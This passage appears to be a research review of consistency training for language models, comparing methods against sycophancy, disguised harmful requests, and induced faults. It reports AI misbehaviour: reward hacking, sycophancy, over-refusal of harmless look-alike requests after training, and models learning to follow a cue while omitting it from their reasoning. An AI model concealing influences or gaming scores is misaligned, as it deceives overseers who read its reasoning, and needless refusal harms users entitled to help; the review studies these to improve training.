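h₀ contains the original model's activations on the clean prompt, which stay fixed, and h contains the activations that the model being trained produces on the wrapped prompt. The loss doesn't include the answer. If a token had only two activations, (1.0, 2.0) in the clean prompt and (1.5, 1.0) in the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.5² + 1.0² = 1.25.

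Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They ran the small Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting activations in only one layer gave 65%, so they trained on all layers.

The loss covers only the shared ending because training on every position made the model behave erratically. This limits the method when the user's misleading remark follows the question, since the shared ending may then contain little more than the tokens that close the prompt.

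### Less sycophancy, but more refusals

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning switched off. The test questions came from MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided suggestion: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
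|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally on the Gemma models, by 10 to 15 points, and mostly left accuracy intact. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with. BCT reduced its sycophancy by three points, while the reduction with ACT was small enough to be chance, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points with ACT.

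The two methods differed much more on harmful requests. People disguise such requests by setting them in a role-play, adding distracting text or burying them among harmless ones, and a model that refuses the plain request may answer the disguised one. Irpan and colleagues collected 830 to 1,330 cases of this kind per model and trained each model to treat the disguised request like the plain one. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that merely look harmful, using two tests with 191 prompts in total. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

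| Training | Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm test) | Harmful requests answered (WildguardTest) | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 88.3% |

BCT nearly closed the gap on ClearHarm, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless look-alikes from about one in 16 to about one in four. ACT left most of the weakness in place, and its drop on harmless requests is within the margin of error. Combining the two methods gave about the same result as BCT alone.

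The training data probably caused the drop in helpfulness. Every target answer was a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing anything that looked unusual. Developers normally include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. The drop was also smaller on other models. With BCT, Gemma 3 27B's compliance on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while its rate of answering such harmless requests fell by only about four points. The two tests also don't represent ordinary use, since they consist entirely of borderline requests.

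Both methods rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues ensured this by keeping a harmful request only if the model refused its undisguised version. Without such a filter, training can spread bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger on models that already misbehaved.

Training can also target other parts of the model. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched the pattern of attention between tokens. Across five models, this left only 2% of the original sycophancy on one test, much less than BCT did. But in long conversations where a user kept rejecting the model's work, only BCT reduced the model's expressions of distress, while all the methods that matched internal states made them more frequent. Matching internal states therefore cannot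 reliably replace training on answers.

### Where the training answers come from

BCT uses answers that the model itself wrote shortly before training. Reusing answers from an older model could save effort, but Irpan and colleagues found that it can do serious damage. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy with answers from GPT-3.5, it learned to imitate the weaker model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, did no such damage in the experiment on harmful requests. The model trained on them answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than the BCT model did.

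Even the model's own answers go out of date during training, because the model changes and the answers don't. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore have the model write new responses at every step. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state. The model in training, the *student*, sees the wrapped prompt and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model, the *teacher*, sees the clean prompt and scores each token that the student wrote. The score for a token is

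δ = log(probability from the student) − log(probability from the teacher)

Training makes tokens with a high δ less probable. Suppose that after the remark about 2+2, the student assigns 60% probability to A and 40% to B, while the teacher assigns 2% to A and 98% to B. If the student outputs A, δ is log(0.60/0.02), or 3.4, and training makes A less probable. If it outputs B, δ is −0.9, and training makes B more probable. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so the developer doesn't need a set of target answers.

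This matters because a model has to continue its own text when people use it. The responses used in BCT are written for clean prompts, so they never mention a user's opinion. But a model that reads an opinion may begin its reasoning by noting that the user seems confident about D and probably wants to hear D. The BCT data has no examples of how to continue from there. With on-policy training, the student writes such sentences during training, and the teacher's scores steer it away from them or back towards the question. Han and colleagues also argue that training on fixed answers leads a model to memorize their surface form and generalize poorly to new prompts.

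Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b, which can all reason before answering, chose the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and 8.1% after on-policy training. Most of that 8.1% is probably ordinary error, because after on-policy training the models chose the suggested option only 1 to 3 percentage points more often than they did without any suggestion.

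In one example, the prompt contains a question about which factor raises the risk of lung cancer and a note that a leading expert favors saturated fat. The fine-tuned Qwen model recalled a study that pointed to high doses of beta-carotene and identified that as the likely answer. It then chose saturated fat because it misread the medical question as an instruction to defer to the expert. The model with on-policy training recalled the same study and answered correctly.

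On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning on fixed answers caused losses as large as 28 points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. In the sycophancy experiment, fine-tuning on fixed answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

Those losses are much larger than the one or two points that Chua and colleagues saw with the same basic method, so training details must matter too. Chua and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions, while Han and colleagues describe fine-tuning on the paired prompts alone. In the experiments on harmful requests, where training on fixed answers reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on all three general tests, supervised fine-tuning also used ten times the learning rate of on-policy training. A more carefully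 tuned version of BCT might lose less.

The main drawback of on-policy training is that it is slow, because the student generates several responses to each prompt and the teacher scores them all. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues needed about 48 hours to train three models this way, while six runs of supervised fine-tuning took about two and a half hours, including the time to generate the answers.

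The teacher's prompt can also contain more than the student's. In another experiment, the teacher saw a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe. The student learned to mention such hazards without being asked, and two of the three models did so more reliably than after supervised fine-tuning. A developer could similarly try giving the teacher a precise restatement of a vague request and the student the original. This would resemble Yu and colleagues' distillation of Rephrase and Respond, except that the model would train on its own current responses.

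### Hiding a cue's influence

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) objects that BCT can teach a model to conceal what influenced it. The target answers come from a prompt without the cue, so they never mention it. Training therefore penalizes both following the cue and mentioning it. A model could learn not to mention the cue better than it learns not to follow it, and so keep following the cue while leaving it out of its reasoning. This would mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to find out how the model understood the request.

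Their alternative, *Rate Matching Consistency Training* (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning and looks only at the final answers. The model answers the clean and the wrapped prompt many times each. Let p be the share of answers that match the cue on the wrapped prompt, and p₀ the share on the clean prompt. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. In an example from Imran and colleagues, a model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. As p approaches 5%, both rewards shrink to zero. The reasoning can take any form, including "The user suggests B, but...", because the reward doesn't depend on it.

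Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts that included an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on very hard questions with this and five other kinds of cue. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only RMCT significantly improved gpt-oss-20b.

To measure concealment, they looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested option. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, even when the training had not included that kind of cue. After RMCT, mentions did not decline significantly for any of the five new cues, although gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less. So a reward based only on answers reduces the pressure to conceal but doesn't remove it.

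The questions were too hard for these models, which weakens the evidence. Accuracy stayed at or below about 25%, so a model that was mostly guessing would sometimes switch to the suggested option by chance and have no influence to report. But chance switching can't easily explain why BCT lowered the rate of mentions so sharply, especially since a comparison model trained only on clean prompts showed no such drop. The size of the drop also depends on how often the model mentioned the suggestion before BCT. Chua and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's answers by hand and found that, before BCT, it mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4% of the cases where it gave the suggested answer, and in none afterward.

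RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT. But RMCT used 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in total, four times as many as in the BCT training set.

### Right suggestions lose their influence too

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT on the same data, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four methods reduced the influence of the cue used in training. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of that influence and BCT removed the least. On Gemma, the model trained with RMCT answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue, which made it look resistant to cues suggesting other letters. This bias accounted for much of RMCT's apparent advantage on new kinds of cue.

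The earlier experiments had tested only wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large or larger for right suggestions as for wrong ones.

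A model that ignores the remark completely gets the best possible score under all four methods. Whether ignoring it is a fault depends on who made it. A guess from someone who knows no more than the model deserves little weight, but a doctor's opinion about a patient is evidence, and a model that has learned to disregard opinions may disregard that one too. Gupta and colleagues tried to preserve the model's response to right suggestions by using the answer key to correct BCT's targets. This preserved more of that response, but the model also resisted wrong suggestions less. They point to a more promising approach from other researchers, who made suggestions right half the time and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. That method also needs an answer key.

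The suggestion's position also mattered. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow it more than it had before training. Stronger wording doesn't explain the difference, because among suggestions that the original Llama had followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the influence of those before the answer options and 17% of the influence of those after them. Varying the suggestion's position during training made BCT work on both models when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, but halved its benefit on Llama when the suggestion came at the beginning.

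Both models are small and answered without reasoning, and the comparison did not include on-policy consistency training. But any developer can easily check the effect of position by moving the same remark around the prompt and repeating the test. A test that always puts the remark where it appeared in training can make the model look much more resistant than it will be with real users, who may state their opinion last.

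## When consistency training strengthens a bad habit

BCT copies a model's answers to clean prompts, and ACT copies its activations on them, so both rely on the model already behaving well on those prompts. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model has a bad habit before training. If training strengthens the habit, it becomes fixed in the weights, and any later round of consistency training will copy it as normal behavior.

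The experiment has three phases:

1. The researchers fine-tune an ordinary open model until it shows a particular fault.
2. The faulty model answers new prompts (500 in one example), and a consistency method turns its answers into training data.
3. The researchers fine-tune the faulty model on that data and measure the fault again.

BCT and ACT use pairs of clean and wrapped prompts instead of the second phase. Africa and Mani created 108 faulty models. They gave each of four faults to five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, five times per model with different random settings, and to two models with 70 billion parameters, once per model.

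### Four faults and seven methods

| Fault | Training that caused it | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems | Users give wrong answers | 77.6% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 24 tasks with flaws to exploit | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Giving subtly risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
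| Spurious correlations | Rating restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" went with positive ratings | Reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |

About 20 examples were enough to make the models sycophantic. The examples were harmless because the user was right each time, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that returns the expected test results without computing them. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behavior that spreads well beyond the narrow subject of the training. A *spurious correlation* is a clue that accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't cause it. Relying on such a clue is the closest of the four faults to prompt sensitivity, because an irrelevant word changes the answer.

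The seven methods are BCT, ACT and five that turn the model's own answers into training data:

- **Self-confidence:** the model writes three answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest average log probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding:** the model writes three answers using different procedures for picking tokens, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- **Multi-view consistency:** the model answers plainly, step by step and in a structured data format, and the researchers keep the plain answer if another model judges that at least one of the others agrees with it.
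- **Self-refinement:** the model drafts an answer and then improves it.
- **Self-rewarding:** the model scores its own answer from 0 to 5, and the score becomes part of the training text.

### Less reward hacking, more sycophancy

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A negative number means the fault became less common.

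| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

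Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani mainly counted the runs in which each fault decreased. ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and BCT in 19 of 20. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, far fewer than expected by chance. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which could easily be chance, so the 10-point average rise in sycophancy under BCT is weak evidence of harm. For spurious correlations, the ACT and BCT results went in opposite directions, but neither was statistically significant.

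The paper also gives −21.5 as the average for diverse decoding on reward hacking, without explaining why it differs from −27.7. The −27.7 covers 25 runs on the smaller models, 20 of which improved. The −21.5 appears next to a success rate of 74%, which matches 20 of 27 runs, so it seems to include the two 70-billion-parameter models. For both averages to be right, reward hacking must have risen by about 56 points on average in those two runs. The paper's total of 602 runs also doesn't match its tables, because it counts 80 runs of ACT and BCT and the tables list 160.

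The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. After either method, average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was between 26% and 28%, when guessing would give 25%. After the other five methods it was about 52%. A badly damaged model would hack less because it could no longer carry out the hack. It might also look more sycophantic, because the model that judged the replies could only choose "agreed" or "corrected", and a confused reply that didn't correct the user could be marked "agreed". The MMLU scores are uncertain, though, because the paper's breakdown by model gives a much lower average for the other five methods than its breakdown by method.

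The average rise in sycophancy under those five methods comes almost entirely from one model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Each of the five smaller models accounts for about a fifth of the runs, so the base Llama contributes about 4.0 points to the overall average of 4.1. The other three models must have averaged almost no change.

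Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning strongly protects a model against this effect. Their comparison uses only one pair of models, and two of the three models that averaged little change, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models, so something particular to Llama may matter too. Across all methods and models, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, but this count doesn't separate runs with no change from runs that got worse, which makes it weaker evidence of a general problem than it may seem.

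### What happens when the highest score wins

Self-confidence and diverse decoding both choose the highest-scoring of several answers. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to show the fault as an answer picked at random, and adding candidates never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

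Two candidates are enough to show why. Suppose the model writes two independent answers with scores S₁ and S₂, and the method keeps the one with the higher score. The winning score is never lower than S₁, so if η never falls with the score,

η(max(S₁, S₂)) ≥ η(S₁)

for every possible pair. Averaged over all pairs, the left side is the fault rate among chosen answers, and the right side is the fault rate among ordinary answers. The left side needs only the winner's score because the answers are independent, so the loser's score reveals nothing more about whether the winner is faulty.

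For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer shows the fault 50% of the time. If we pick the better of two answers, it has a high score 75% of the time, because both answers score low only a quarter of the time. Its fault rate is therefore 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. For the best of four answers, the rate is almost 59%. If the two fault rates were swapped, picking the better of two would lower the rate to 45%.

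To see whether this explained their results, Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score and measured the fault rate in each group. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For diverse decoding on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If the average was near the middle of that range, choosing training answers by this score could have changed their fault rate by at most about five points.

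The study doesn't establish why the curves are flat, but the scores were not designed to detect these faults. A high average log probability means an answer is typical of the model, and after the first phase, faulty answers are typical too. There may also be few answers without hacks for a score to separate from the rest, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct hacked in roughly 86% to 93% of answers, whatever their score.

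That model's curve was one of the few with a visible slope, and the top-scoring answers were the least likely to show the fault. Africa and Mani describe the slope as a sign of amplification, but under their own proposition it predicts a reduction. Reward hacking did fall in this model, by an average of 14.9 points.

### Training on answers that nobody selected

Since selection explained so little, Africa and Mani ran a control without it. They had the faulty model write one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, then trained it on those answers without scoring or filtering them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, more than under three of the seven methods. Emergent misalignment fell by 0.8 points and sycophancy by 0.7, while spurious correlations rose by 1.2. So fine-tuning a model on its own answers can weaken some faults even without a consistency method. Diverse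 decoding and BCT still reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

In a related test on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. For all three methods, using one candidate reduced reward hacking more than using 16. They conclude that the reduction comes mainly from a shift in the whole set of training answers, which differ in style and content from what the faulty model would normally write.

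The researchers also replaced some of the training answers with answers from other models. Replacing half with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Replacing half with answers from the stronger 70B Instruct model shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than their quality, but the numbers are rough. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures both describe training with no answers replaced, yet they differ by more than five points. The paper also gives a starting hacking rate of 22.8% for this test, so the 39.0% reduction cannot be in percentage points.

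The control didn't raise average sycophancy, but four of the five methods that produce training answers did. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selection cause the rise, which their results only partly support. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest rises of the five, yet neither chooses among several answers. Diverse decoding does, but it slightly lowered average sycophancy. When the researchers compared matching runs, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control. Revising or grading an answer might make it more agreeable, but the researchers didn't test that.

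Choosing answers with an outside model produced a similar pattern. Many developers select training data with a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers. When Africa and Mani did this, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The average rise was just 1.5 points, however, so the evidence that sycophancy rises is stronger than the evidence for how much it rises.

Africa and Mani suggest that the faults respond differently because some are more stable than others. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. If a model agrees with users under every wording and sampling method, a procedure that rewards consistent answers has no inconsistency to correct. As evidence, they gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the models' answers diverged about ten times as much on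 reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different wordings. The reward-hacking tasks are also much more varied than problems about common divisors, and that alone could make the answers more varied.

The results were different for the 70-billion-parameter models. With the five methods other than BCT and ACT, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points, and spurious correlations fell in nine, by 25.5. Larger models may hack in a more stable way, as Africa and Mani propose, but ten runs per fault are too few to settle this. A developer who tested consistency training on a small model could get the opposite result on a large one.

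### Why the same training reduced sycophancy elsewhere

Chua and colleagues used BCT to make GPT-3.5 less sycophantic, and Irpan and colleagues got similar results on other models with both BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. The earlier studies used ordinary models that usually answered clean prompts well, while the faulty models may have shown the fault on clean prompts too.

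If BCT worked perfectly, a model would show the fault as often on wrapped prompts as on clean ones. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to 80% of wrapped prompts. Training would lower that rate to 20% if the model gives the same answer to 20% of clean prompts, but would raise it to 90% if the model gives that answer to 90% of clean prompts.

Africa and Mani don't report how often their sycophantic models failed on clean prompts, and their sample prompts fit the explanation poorly. In the clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped version, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that correctly answers 7 would learn to give the same answer when a user suggests 14, which would make it less sycophantic. For the explanation to hold, the models must have got many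 plain problems wrong, or other clean prompts must have included opinions. Damage from the training is another possible cause.

An experiment by Gautam, Shah and colleagues provides better support for the general idea. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples together with an instruction that asked for the bad behavior. The models then behaved well without the instruction, but restoring it could bring back the bad behavior. The researchers next used BCT to train the models to respond to prompts with the instruction as they did to prompts without it. Harmful answers became rare even when the prompt included the instruction or a paraphrase of it. As in Africa and Mani's study, the researchers had created the fault on purpose, but here the models had good behavior of their own to copy.

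Consistency training can also spread a good behavior to situations where it is inappropriate. Gautam and colleagues report in a post on their experiments that using BCT to reduce a Gemma model's expressions of distress also made it worse at refusing harmful requests. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which helps when a user keeps rejecting its work but not when a request is dangerous.

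### Artificial faults and real misreadings

Africa and Mani acknowledge that faults created on purpose may not behave like those that arise in ordinary development. They created theirs by briefly fine-tuning models on narrow data, and any further fine-tuning might disturb such a recent change. That could explain why the control reduced reward hacking without selecting anything. A habit that formed over a model's whole training could be harder to remove. The faults were also unusually common. A model that is sycophantic in 78% of test replies is a poor source of its own training data, but a deployed model with a rarer fault would supply mostly good examples.

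The researchers also excluded runs in which the first phase failed to produce the fault. They dropped a planned fifth fault, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, because it appeared in fewer than 20% of attempts. The results therefore describe faults that are easy to create. The study also doesn't cover deliberate deception.

Using a model's own answers as the standard is also risky when its usual reading of a request is wrong, although none of the four faults is a misreading. Taking "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, for example, is a different kind of error from trying to please someone or exploit a score.

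Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, using supervised examples or human feedback. They warn developers not to assume that more candidates make the result safer, and advise testing for harmful behavior both before and after training, especially when model size changes. Their own results show why the later test should be broad. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests where lower is safer, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Many of the same runs had reduced the fault the researchers were tracking.

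To apply this advice to misreadings, a developer could have people mark the intended reading of a sample of ambiguous requests before training. The developer should then correct the answers to requests the model usually misreads, or leave those requests out of the training set. After training, the developer can use the same sample to check whether the model has lost any correct readings it produced before.
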